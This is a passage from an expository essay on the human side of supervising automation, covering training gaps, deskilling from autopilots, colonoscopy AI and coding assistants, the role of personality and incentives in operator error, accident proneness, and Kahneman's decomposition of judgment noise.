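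Employers can also create inexperience by how they staff and train crews. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), an analysis for the US Army Research Laboratory, attributes Patriot's attacks on friendly aircraft to misclassified radar tracks. But the system had also successfully engaged Iraqi ballistic missiles in automatic mode while its operators only monitored it, so crews had some reason to trust it.

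Hawley and colleagues argue that automation changed the operators' job into supervisory control before anyone properly understood what the new job involved or how to prepare people for it. They use Jens Rasmussen's distinction between practised actions such as entering commands, decisions that follow a known rule, and reasoning about situations that no rule covers. Automation takes over most of the practised actions and many of the rule-based decisions. This leaves the crew with the reasoning, which beginners are least ready to do.

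Hawley and colleagues therefore suggest training operators in stages over a career. Operators would first learn to monitor the system and intervene, then to improve their understanding of it and adjust its instructions, and finally to plan. Between stages they would practise their new skills on the job. An army that moved people to other posts after the first stage would always have beginners at the console.

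The British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. It described them as fully trained, but said their training had focused on generic threats, not on threats specific to Iraq or on identifying false alarms. They had learned what an attack looks like, but not enough about what can be mistaken for one. Their certificates would not have shown this gap, and more years in the job might not have filled it, because a crew in peacetime sees no enemy missiles and may see few convincing false alarms.

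## How automation prevents and erodes skill

The gap in the Patriot crews' knowledge came from their training, but automation can cause similar gaps by doing the work people would have learned from. It can also lead to deskilling, in which people lose a skill they once had because they no longer practice it. During a fault, a controller who has forgotten how to trace a leak may look much like one who never knew. Researchers have to test the same people before and after a period of using the automation to show that a skill has faded, and compare people who learned with and without the machine to show that it never formed.

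### What airline pilots forget

In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at mental work such as recalling procedures and keeping track of the aircraft's position.

Airline pilots fly regularly but leave much of the work to machines. To find out whether this erodes their flying skills, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. For parts of the test, they flew without the autopilot, which moves the controls, or without the flight director, which shows a pilot what movements to make. All 16 had practised flying without these aids in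 their early training, but only two still did so even occasionally.

The pilots' manual flying skills had held up fairly well. While arriving at the airport with both aids off, they went off course on only one of 48 assignments. They strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed on 15% of assignments, compared with 8% when the autopilot was flying, a difference that could be due to chance. They had more trouble when only part of the automation was on, which a loss of manual skill is unlikely to explain. In the climb after an abandoned landing, they missed 38% of assigned speeds when they steered by the flight director and let the automation control thrust, but only 6% when they did everything themselves.

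The pilots did worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which follows the route and shows it on a map. Nearly all could tune in an old radio beacon and fly to it. But seven of the 16 were off by two nautical miles or more in judging where they should abandon the approach, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made no significant error. Casner told Inside Science that keeping a mental picture of the aircraft's position is "flat-out intellectual work".

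The researchers also disabled the system that announces instrument failures, without telling the pilots, and introduced three faults. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots did each thing.

| | Faulty altimeter | Faulty heading indicator | Wrong airspeed on every display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remarked that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Cross-checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the problem | 13 | 9 | 15 |
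| Strayed from the altitude or heading, or set off the stall warning | 12 | 6 | 15 |

The pilots noticed almost every fault, but many found the cause too late or not at all. All five who failed to check another altimeter strayed from their altitude. The airspeed fault resembled the one on Air France 447. When the stall warning first went off, 14 pilots correctly lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times.

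Nobody had tested these pilots' ability to diagnose faults before they began to use automation, so automation may have eroded that ability, or some of them may never have had it. All 16 said they had received considerable early training in flying by hand, but only 13 said the same about dealing with puzzling instrument readings. Pilots who still practised dealing with such readings at their airline did no better than the rest, perhaps because the practice covered only a few familiar failures.

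Casner and colleagues have some evidence that pilots lose skills they don't practise. About every two minutes, they asked the pilots what they were thinking about, and those whose thoughts wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). They think pilots keep practising navigation mentally if they follow what the computer is doing, and lose the skill if they daydream. But pilots prone to daydreaming could also have made more errors because they paid less attention during the test.

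### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Unlike the pilot study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) includes measurements from before the automation was introduced. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The study covers 19 Polish doctors, each with more than 2,000 colonoscopies behind them, at four centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The system ran on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work before and after they began using it.

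In the three months before the doctors began using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

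The patients may have differed in other ways. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists. Diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and the researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients who had unaided examinations had been referred. Detection rates also fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, as they would if luck had partly raised the earlier figures. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain in *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged caution about blaming AI alone.

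The examinations done with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the 734 patients examined this way. Across 20 randomised trials, AI raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points, so we would expect a rate of about 36% if neither the doctors nor the patients had changed. Even if the doctors' unaided rate had dropped by six points, their rate with AI should have been about 30%. A change in patients would explain why it was so low. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without it.

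They argue that doctors this experienced are unlikely to have changed much over a few months for unrelated reasons, but this defence also weakens their conclusion. If the doctors' skills are so stable, it is surprising that a few months of part-time AI use would damage them. The doctors also kept practising, since they did nearly half of the later examinations unaided.

Budzyń and colleagues' explanation is that doctors who are used to the AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the doctors may still have had the skill but stopped using it fully, which is closer to complacency than to deskilling and might be easier to reverse. The study did not record how long the doctors spent looking for growths, which would have helped distinguish complacency from deskilling.

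### Learning to program with an assistant

Researchers can study how automation prevents skill more directly than how it erodes skill, because they can randomly assign people to learn with or without the machine. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to write two features using Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. Half had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request. All had up to 35 minutes for the task and then took a quiz without AI.

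Both researchers are associated with Anthropic, which reports that the programmers with AI scored 50% on average and those without it 67%. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The largest gap was in debugging, or finding what is wrong with code and why. People who supervise an agent need that ability most. The programmers without AI had made more errors during the task, and the researchers think fixing them was good practice.

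The assistant did not harm everyone's learning equally. From screen recordings, the researchers identified six ways of using it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
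| Let it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The seven who asked only about concepts scored about as well as people without AI and were no slower. However, the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions may have been better learners anyway. An average for only two people is also weak evidence.

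*Opinionated Read*, a programmer's critique of the study on sicpers.info, objects that a quiz taken minutes after a task can't show what people retain. It also points out that among programmers with one to three years of Python experience, those with AI finished much faster and did not score significantly worse. That subgroup was small enough that the test could easily have missed a real loss, but the result leaves some doubt about whether the least experienced suffer most.

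Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, addressed the objection about timing by testing people twice. They gave 55 computing students three short tasks in C, to do with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group submitted better code, scoring 89% against 69%, so a teacher who marked only the code would have thought they had learned more. But they remembered less about the work, both immediately afterwards (41% against 53%) and two days later (39% against 52%). The gap hardly changed, so they had probably learned less in the first place rather than forgotten faster. However, some of the questions were about details of the submitted solutions, which people who had not written them could hardly be expected to know.

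### When AI helps people learn

Other experiments have found smaller losses, and some have found gains. For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had adults solve fractions online with AI help, then removed the AI without warning. They improved the design in a second experiment by testing ability before the AI appeared. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that AI helped undergraduates who had 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. The table compares people's later scores without AI.

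| Experiment | Learners | Time of test | Learned with AI | Learned without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers | At once | 50% | 67% |
| Bergh and Vassar | 55 computing students | Two days later | 39% | 52% |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 585 adults | At once | 71% | 77% |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 undergraduates | One week later | 54% | 50% |

Participants in these experiments had different reasons to learn. Contractor and Reyes told undergraduates that their main task was to learn, and based part of their pay on performance. Students with AI spent a larger share of their time reading and searching, and a smaller share writing. Shen and Tamkin told programmers to expect a quiz but encouraged them to work as fast as possible, and Liu and colleagues paid people the same regardless of how many answers they got right. Most workplaces probably resemble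 these last two experiments more, because employers usually want the job finished. The undergraduates were also learning facts and concepts, which a good explanation can teach, while programmers may have to struggle with faulty code to learn how to repair it.

How well people later perform on their own also seems to depend on what they ask the AI to do. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. But people who said they had not used the AI at all solved 89%, compared with 77% in the group that never had it. Both had practised without help, so the difference probably came from the people themselves, even though the groups had scored about equally on the first test. Similar self-selection could explain part of the gap between good and bad uses of the assistant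 in Shen and Tamkin's study.

A trial by Bastani and colleagues avoids this problem by randomly assigning the kind of help students got. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes how about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints instead of solutions, or without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered scores in a later exam without AI by 17%. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127% and did no detectable harm in the exam. So the same underlying model can be harmful or roughly harmless to learning, depending on how much of the work it leaves to the student.

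Experience may also affect who benefits. Contractor and Reyes report that in a trial by Autor and colleagues, using an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers, but not of junior ones. Students can benefit too. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Daniel Schwarcz describes a trial he helped run at the University of Minnesota, in which law students who used AI early in a task did better later without it. Midwest Frontier AI points out that the comparison group used AI too, but only for a final edit, so the trial did not directly test AI against no AI.

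### The next generation of supervisors

Bainbridge warned in 1983 that automated plants were relying on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills. The warning applies to any job where people learn to judge work by first doing it. *Who learns to think like a lawyer* (Cline, 2026) describes how a junior lawyer drafts a memorandum, a senior lawyer marks it up, and the junior revises it. If an AI system writes the draft, the firm still gets its memorandum, but the junior misses the practice that would have taught her to correct one.

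The damage could take a long time to appear. Suppose a plant hires the same number of people every year, everyone stays for 30 years, and people become supervisors after 15. If the plant automates today, every supervisor for the next 15 years will have learned the work by hand. After 22.5 years, only half of the supervisors will have, and after 30 years none will. The plant could have a good record for the first 15 years without testing whether its new recruits can supervise. By the time the first of them is in charge, few people may be left who could teach the missing skills.

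The same delay makes the prediction hard to check. Casner and colleagues tested pilots who had learned to fly by hand before they relied on automation, and they warn that their reassuring result about hand skills may not hold if airlines reduce that early training. Shen and Tamkin's programmers worked on their task for at most 35 minutes, and neither programming experiment tested people more than two days later. In a working paper summarised in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months and estimated that those who took up AI got better homework marks but lower marks in closed-book exams. The researchers did not assign AI at random, and school exams are very different from running a plant.

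Fan argues that nobody can yet tell whether AI is keeping people from developing skills across a whole population. Companies have records of millions of conversations with AI systems, but these don't show what the users can later do alone. The experiments that do measure this are small. Fan also cites research suggesting that firms that adopt AI hire fewer junior staff. If that continues, fewer people may be available to become supervisors, even if the novices who are hired learn well.

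### Skills that people no longer need

Some skills can disappear without harm. Anthropic, for instance, expects that as AI writes more of the code, remembering the exact syntax of a programming language will matter less than designing whole systems. Not every forgotten command is a loss of competence, and a person could use the time spent keeping up an obsolete skill to learn a useful one.

An operator still needs a skill if she must ever, even rarely, take over the task or judge the machine's output unaided. A programmer can forget a command she can always look up, but if she has to decide whether an agent's code is safe, she must be able to read the code and find its faults. It is harder to decide whether pilots still need to know how to navigate by the old radio beacons. That skill is obsolete if an aircraft can never lose its flight management computer, or if another reliable system would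 replace it. Pilots clearly still need to be able to diagnose a false airspeed reading, because the autopilot may hand over the aircraft just when the reading goes wrong.

A doctor who always has AI still needs to be able to detect growths without it, because the AI will miss some, and she can find those only by looking where it has marked nothing. She therefore needs this skill in every examination, including those in which the AI works normally.

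Practising a skill that seems useless can also teach people one they need. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study may never need to write Trio code by hand again, but those who did made mistakes, fixed them and did better at debugging. An employer who stops teaching people to write code because machines can do it will have to find another way to teach them to recognise bad code.

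## How character affects the supervision of machines

Two operators with the same training and practice may supervise a machine differently because of their character. One checks every reading, while the other trusts the machine or acts on the first idea that comes to mind. Psychologists have found lasting differences of this kind, but most are too small to predict what one person will do in a particular incident. People also easily blame an error on bad character when chance, fatigue or a badly designed job would explain it just as well.

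### Poor judgment and bad intentions

Character here means the lasting traits that affect a person's judgment. They include conscientiousness (being careful, reliable and self-disciplined), impulsivity, overconfidence, deference to machines, honesty, and care for the people a decision affects.

Some of these dispositions make judgment worse. An impulsive controller who wants to keep the plant safe may still shut down the wrong pump because she did not check a second gauge. Dishonesty and indifference can instead lead people with sound judgment to act badly. For example, a controller may recognise a leak at once but keep quiet because a shutdown would cost him his bonus. His sensitivity (d') is excellent, but he lacks what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions. Training him to recognise leaks faster would not help, and he would pass any test of that skill.

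### What personality predicts

Psychologists often describe personality with five broad traits, known as the Big Five: conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other unpleasant emotions), extraversion, agreeableness and openness to experience. *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction* (Brady, Shermadou and colleagues, 2020), research for the US Air Force, pooled studies of how these traits and several mental abilities relate to performance. The table shows some of the resulting correlations. A correlation runs from −1 to +1, and 0 means no relationship.

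| Characteristic | Working with automation | Monitoring | Multitasking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.26 | 0.19 | −0.07 |
| Neuroticism | −0.17 | −0.15 | −0.16 |
| Working memory | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Control of attention (self-rated) | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

Conscientious people were better at monitoring but slightly worse at multitasking, and the multitasking effect was in the same direction in every study. Brady and colleagues suggest that attention to detail hinders people when they have too much to do. They cite an experiment in which conscientious people with a heavy workload relied less on the automation, were less accurate and missed more tasks. A controller who checks everything a reliable machine does may have no time left for a reading that requires her attention.

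Working memory predicted performance better than either personality trait. The personality results for work with automation come from only a few studies, so the 95% interval for conscientiousness is wide, from 0.08 to 0.42.

Research on other jobs has produced similar figures. Wilmot and Ones (2019) combined 92 meta-analyses covering more than 1.1 million people and found an average correlation of 0.20 between conscientiousness and a wide range of work outcomes. Sackett and colleagues (2022) re-estimated how well various hiring methods predict job performance and found a correlation of 0.19 for conscientiousness.

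With a correlation of 0.2, differences in conscientiousness account for 4% of the variance in performance (the square of 0.2). If both follow normal curves and we pick two operators at random, the more conscientious one will perform better about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

A correlation of 0.2 can still help an employer who is choosing among many applicants. If she hires the most conscientious 10 out of 100, their average performance should be about 0.35 standard deviations above the average for all applicants, or better than that of about 64% of them. But she could learn very little from the same test about whether a particular operator missed an alarm because he was careless.

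The effect of a trait can also depend on the task. In one experiment, 161 college students looked for threats in a simulation of an unmanned ground vehicle, monitoring two or four displays with automation that was 75% or 95% reliable. The demands of the task influenced the results most. Students high in neuroticism performed worse, but only in some conditions. The researchers compared five traits with many outcomes, so some of the patterns may be due to chance. Still, the results fit Brady and colleagues' finding that a trait can help with one task and hinder another.

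### Are some people naturally complacent?

Deference to machines might be a distinct character trait. In the early 1990s, researchers developed a questionnaire to measure "complacency potential", a person's general tendency to leave automation unchecked. One item asks whether people feel safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller.

Singh (1993), in *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation*, compared scores on a complacency questionnaire with how well people detected malfunctions. Twenty-four non-pilots steered and managed fuel by hand in a flight simulation while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. Among people with high complacency scores, those who scored higher tended to catch fewer malfunctions (the correlation between score and detection rate was −0.42).

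That would account for 18% of the variance, but the group was very small. If half of the 24 counted as high scorers, the 95% interval would run from about −0.80 to +0.20, which includes zero. Extraversion was unrelated to how well people monitored.

There is clearer evidence for the influence of circumstances than for that of character. People in the same experiment missed more failures when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. Competing tasks matter too. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people detected failures very efficiently when they had no other task.

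In a later survey, 475 people said how closely they would monitor automation in imagined situations, such as riding in a self-driving car when they had a lot to do. Scores on the original questionnaire barely correlated with their answers (−0.08). New questions about monitoring itself, such as whether constant checking is a waste of time, correlated more strongly (−0.38). But people who call checking a waste of time will naturally say they would do less of it, and the researchers did not observe how closely anyone monitored automation.

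Although deference is called a trait, it may also change with experience. Some people believe that a machine either works perfectly or is broken. Brady and colleagues cite research in which such people trusted automation more at first but lost trust faster after it made an error. A programmer who thinks this way might approve everything an AI agent requests until its first obvious mistake, then refuse harmless requests.

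### The five hazardous attitudes

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has tried to deal with character directly by teaching pilots to recognise five "hazardous attitudes" in themselves and to answer each with a memorised phrase, or antidote. *Plan Continuation Error and the Five Hazardous Attitudes* (Rosser, 2025) lists the attitudes.

| Attitude | How the pilot thinks | Antidote |
|---|---|---|
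| Macho | Taking risks will impress people | "Taking chances is foolish." |
| Impulsivity | I must do something, anything, quickly | "Not so fast. Think first." |
| Resignation | Nothing I do will make a difference | "I'm not helpless. I can make a difference." |
| Invulnerability | Accidents happen to other people | "It could happen to me." |
| Anti-authority | Rules are for others | "Follow the rules. They are usually right." |

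The training includes a test that is supposed to reveal a pilot's strongest attitudes. An early version appears in the AOPA Air Safety Foundation's *Aeronautical Decision Making for Student and Private Pilots*, a manual written under an FAA contract. Pilots rank five responses to a situation, one for each attitude, so a high score on one attitude lowers the score on others. The test can show which attitude is strongest in a pilot, but not how strong it is. Lester and Bombaci (1984) found that invulnerability was the leading attitude in 43% of 35 civil pilots, but even a very cautious pilot would have a leading attitude.

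The psychologist David Hunter developed scales that avoid this problem by having pilots rate each statement separately, so a pilot can score low on all five attitudes. He found that his scales were more reliable and more valid than the FAA's test.

Hunter checked his measures against pilots' own reports of hazardous events. Molesworth and Chang (2021), in *Predicting Pilots Risk Taking Behaviour*, object that pilots can distort such reports, though they acknowledge the argument for using them, that incidents are rare and accidents rarer still. Pilots who are frank about breaking rules may also be frank about near misses, which would produce a correlation even if their attitudes had caused none of the near misses. Hunter's list of events also includes mechanical failures, which may have nothing to do with a pilot's attitude. According to Molesworth and Chang, his measure of how much risk pilots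 were willing to accept had no predictive value.

Rosser describes a study in which Wetmore and Lu (2006) read 50 randomly chosen reports on fatal accidents in general aviation, which is mostly private flying. They found that the pilots in 37 of the reports had more than one hazardous attitude. These pilots had accepted twice as many risk factors and made five times as many poor decisions as the other pilots.

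These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Wetmore and Lu identified the attitudes from reports that also described the pilots' poor decisions, so they had more reason to find a bad attitude in a pilot who had made more mistakes. They also had no comparison group of pilots who had landed safely, many of whom may have had the same attitudes.

Rosser's own examples have the same weakness. He illustrates impulsivity with a student pilot who hit a gust while landing and pushed the nose down to get the aircraft onto the runway. The student said he had panicked, so he may have been a frightened beginner rather than an impulsive person. Rosser attributes the 1999 crash of American Airlines flight 1420, which killed the captain and 10 passengers, to a feeling of invulnerability, because the crew landed in a thunderstorm with crosswinds above the permitted limit. But investigators also found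 that the crew were tired and under stress. The attitudes may be useful for teaching pilots about common mistakes, even if they don't explain well why a particular pilot crashed.

### Character or circumstances?

Some psychologists and philosophers doubt that character explains much behaviour. Their view, called situationism, is that what people do depends more on their circumstances than on lasting traits. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel argued that measures of personality seldom correlated above 0.3 with behaviour in a particular situation.

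A small change in circumstances can greatly affect whether people help others. Darley and Batson (1973) sent 40 theology students to another building to give a talk, and on the way each passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those in a great hurry. Honesty also varies with the setting. In the 1920s, Hartshorne and May gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal, and found that children who were dishonest in one situation were often honest in another.

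If situationists are right, an employer who wants careful operators should worry more about how much time her operators have than about whom she hires. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitor well when they have no other task, which supports this.

Defenders of traits reply that circumstances do not predict behaviour very precisely either. Some of Darley and Batson's students stopped to help even though they were late. Funder and Ozer (1983) converted the results of several famous situationist experiments into correlations and got values of around 0.4. These are larger than most correlations between personality and behaviour, but they still leave more than 80% of the variance unexplained.

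Another reply is that a single act is a poor measure of a trait, just as a single question is a poor measure of mathematical ability. Averages over many occasions are much more stable. If r is the correlation between a person's behaviour on one occasion and another, the correlation between averages over two sets of n occasions is

R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Suppose the correlation between how carefully operators check the machine on one shift and on another is only 0.2. By this formula, the correlation between their averages over two separate sets of 20 shifts would be 0.83. Seymour Epstein showed in 1979 that real behaviour follows this pattern. It is not very consistent from day to day, but it is highly consistent when averaged over many days.

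Both sides can therefore be right, because an employer with months of records may be able to tell careful operators from careless ones but can't do so from one bad night. The operators must also have worked in similar conditions. If one of them always had the night shift, his average would reflect the shift as well as his character.

### Accident proneness and chance

Managers can seldom average serious accidents in this way, because most people have none. The few who have several stand out, and people naturally suspect that something is wrong with them. In 1926 the British psychologists Farmer and Chambers introduced the term "accident proneness" for a personal tendency to have accidents.

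The idea came from research by Greenwood and Woods (1919) on women in British munitions factories. The table covers 647 women who made shells and had a total of 301 accidents in five weeks. The middle column shows the number of women expected in each row if all of them had faced the same risk and their accident counts had differed only by chance.

| Accidents | Women expected by chance | Women observed |
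|---|---|---|
| None | 406 | 447 |
| 1 | 189 | 132 |
| 2 | 44 | 42 |
| 3 | 7 | 21 |
| 4 or more | 1 | 5 |

If all the women had faced the same risk, about 52 would still have had two or more accidents by chance, and a foreman who took them to be careless would have been wrong about all of them. The actual number was 68, so chance does not explain the whole pattern, and the women's risks probably differed. But the figures do not show whether character was the reason, because some women may have had more dangerous machines, worked longer hours or reported minor injuries more readily.

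Judging workers by their past accidents also overstates the future risk of those who had the most. The 68 women had 169 of the 301 accidents, or 56%. Suppose that the excess over chance came entirely from lasting differences in risk, and that these followed a gamma distribution, a common choice for such data. The same women would then have had only about 77 accidents in the next five weeks, because many of them had been unlucky. Sending them home for those five weeks would have prevented about 25% of all accidents. If the foreman had lectured them in between, he would probably have concluded that the lecture had cut their accidents by more than half, even if it had no effect.

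The same problem arises with people who supervise machines. Suppose a company has 1,000 equally careful operators who each make one serious error every 10 years on average. In a typical year, about five of them will make two or more such errors.

Some people may be more prone to accidents than others. Visser and colleagues (2007) reviewed the research and found that more people had repeated accidents than chance would predict, though the studies defined accident proneness in different ways. Researchers have had more difficulty identifying the trait responsible. One study of US Army aviators measured how far they believed they controlled what happened to them. Several of the measures correlated with recent accidents, but only one correlated with accidents over a whole career. A lasting cause should have correlated with career accidents too, so a recent accident may instead have changed what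 the aviators believed.

### When incentives look like bad character

An operator may also seem careless, timid or dishonest because her employer rewards her for it. Suppose a company requires a programmer to review 400 requests from AI agents in an eight-hour shift, or one every 72 seconds. If a proper check takes two minutes, she can check at most 240 and must approve or reject the other 160 without one, however conscientious she is. A colleague with half the quota could check every request and would seem more careful.

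Penalties can have the same effect even if the operator has plenty of time. Suppose that approving a dangerous request costs the company 50 times as much as delaying a harmless one. She should then stop any request that has more than about a 2% chance of being dangerous. But if her manager notices every delay and only one dangerous approval in 10, her expected penalty for a dangerous approval is only five times her penalty for a delay. It is then in her interest to stop only requests with more than about a 17% chance of being dangerous. Her response criterion has risen without any change in her character or her ability to recognise danger.

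Operators who seem to defer to a system may actually fear blame. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), observes that operators may fail to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves to have been right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it. Some overseers have no authority to change anything. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, an external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, so appointing bolder members would not have been enough.

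Rank can silence an operator in the same way. Rosser uses Empire Airlines flight 8284 as his example of resignation. The aircraft was approaching Lubbock, Texas, in icy conditions when its flaps extended unevenly and a stall warning sounded. The first officer, who was flying, asked whether she should abandon the landing. The captain told her to keep descending and later took over the controls, and the aircraft hit the ground short of the runway. Rosser treats her giving way as resignation, but she had suggested the right action and her superior had overruled her. Authority in the cockpit therefore explains why she gave way at least as well as her character does.

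A banking scandal shows the same confusion on a larger scale. In 2016 American regulators fined Wells Fargo because its employees had opened as many as two million accounts that customers might not have authorised. The bank had dismissed about 5,300 people for such practices. Its independent directors later investigated and put much of the blame on the bank's sales culture and its pressure on employees to meet targets. It is unlikely that one bank happened to hire thousands of unusually dishonest people. Still, many of their colleagues faced similar targets and did not open false accounts, so character may have influenced who did.

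### Can character change?

Personality traits change little if left alone, but they can change during treatment. *A Systematic Review of Personality Trait Change Through Intervention* (Roberts et al., 2017) combined 207 studies that measured personality during some kind of treatment, usually psychotherapy. Over an average of 24 weeks, traits changed by about 0.37 standard deviations, and the changes lasted after treatment ended. Emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, improved the most, followed by extraversion. People treated for anxiety changed more than others.

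These results may not carry over to operators. Most of the people in the studies had sought help, whereas an operator whose employer sends her on a course may see nothing wrong with her character. Patients who feel better may also describe themselves more favourably on a questionnaire without behaving very differently at work. Employers of operators would probably most like to improve conscientiousness, but another trait responded better.

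Even a real change in conscientiousness would probably have little effect on performance. If a programme raised operators' conscientiousness by 0.37 standard deviations, and the trait's correlation of 0.2 with performance were entirely causal, their performance would improve by about 0.07 standard deviations, enough to move an average operator from the 50th percentile to the 53rd.

It may be easier to change what people do than what they are like. According to *Effectiveness of Hazardous Attitudes Mitigation in Pilot Training*, the FAA has claimed that training in decision making reduces pilots' in-flight errors by up to 50%. This is a best case, and the FAA has an interest in its own programme, but any reduction is unlikely to come from changes in personality. An impulsive pilot who has learned to pause and run through a checklist will make fewer impulsive decisions in the cockpit, even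 if her personality stays the same.

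## Telling the limits apart and how they combine

A controller who misses an alarm at 4 a.m. may be exhausted, new to the plant, careless by nature or looking at a badly designed screen. An employer who guesses wrong may send an exhausted expert for training, or give a week off to a beginner who doesn't understand the gauge. To find the cause, the employer has to compare how the same person performs at different times and how different people handle the same cases.

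### Dividing up the error

*Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book *Noise*, compares judgment to shooting at a target. A team is biased if its shots all land to one side and noisy if they scatter. In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman defines bias as the average of the errors and noise as their variability.

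*Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the idea to cancer treatment, gives formulas that amount to

average squared error = bias² + noise²

noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Suppose several controllers estimate, from 0 to 100%, the chance that an odd reading means a real fault. Level noise arises because some controllers give higher estimates than others across all cases. Stable pattern noise arises because each controller consistently responds to particular cases in their own way, so one worries more about pumps and another about valves. Occasion noise arises because the same person judges the same case differently at different times. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

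If the standard deviations are 6 points for level noise, 8 for stable pattern noise and 5 for occasion noise, their squares add to 125, and the total noise is the square root of that, or 11.2 points. An employer who could keep everyone rested and calm might remove all the occasion noise. That would reduce the variance by 25 out of 125, or 20%, but the total noise only from 11.2 points to 10. About half the original variance comes from the controllers' lasting quirks and would remain.

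The employer would get such figures by having the controllers judge the same cases twice, far enough apart that they forget their first answers. The differences between each person's two answers show occasion noise, the differences between people's overall averages show level noise, and the consistent differences that remain are stable pattern noise. The employer can measure all three without knowing the right answers, but would need them to measure bias.

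An employer who measures only noise can therefore miss fatigue altogether. Suppose everyone on the night shift is tired and underestimates the chance of a fault by 10 points. They agree with one another as well as before, so comparing answers within the shift shows no extra noise. But their average squared error has risen from 125 to 225, because fatigue shared by the whole shift appears as bias. If the same people also work days, comparing their day and night answers would reveal this bias.

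The three kinds of noise only loosely match the three kinds of limit. Temporary states such as fatigue and emotion cause much of the occasion noise, while a gap in one person's knowledge looks like a stable quirk in their judgment. A cautious temperament raises all of a person's estimates, but so does a strict manager. Gaps in training and tiredness both appear as bias when everyone shares them.

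A supervisor's general impression can't replace these measurements. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of a performance rating relates to the person's actual performance, and the rest is noise. A reputation for carelessness may therefore depend partly on who rated the operator and on what day.

### Asking operators and measuring their bodies

The easiest way to detect a state such as fatigue is to ask the operator. Her answer is least reliable after weeks of short sleep, when people stop noticing how impaired they are. She also has a reason to say she is fine if admitting fatigue would lose her a shift's pay. Asking how many hours she slept may work better than asking how she feels, although she can lie in either case.

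The US Army hopes to use sensors to detect when a pilot is faltering, without relying on the pilot's honesty, so that the aircraft's automation can take over some of the work. In *Physiological Monitoring Under Varied Conditions of Workload and Fatigue*, Kelley, Vogl and colleagues (2026) studied 11 army helicopter pilots during 34 hours without sleep, though one dropped out partway. The pilots repeated five tasks, from naming the colours of printed words to flying a full-motion simulator, while sensors monitored their hearts, brain waves and eyes. The researchers also varied the workload in four of the tasks.

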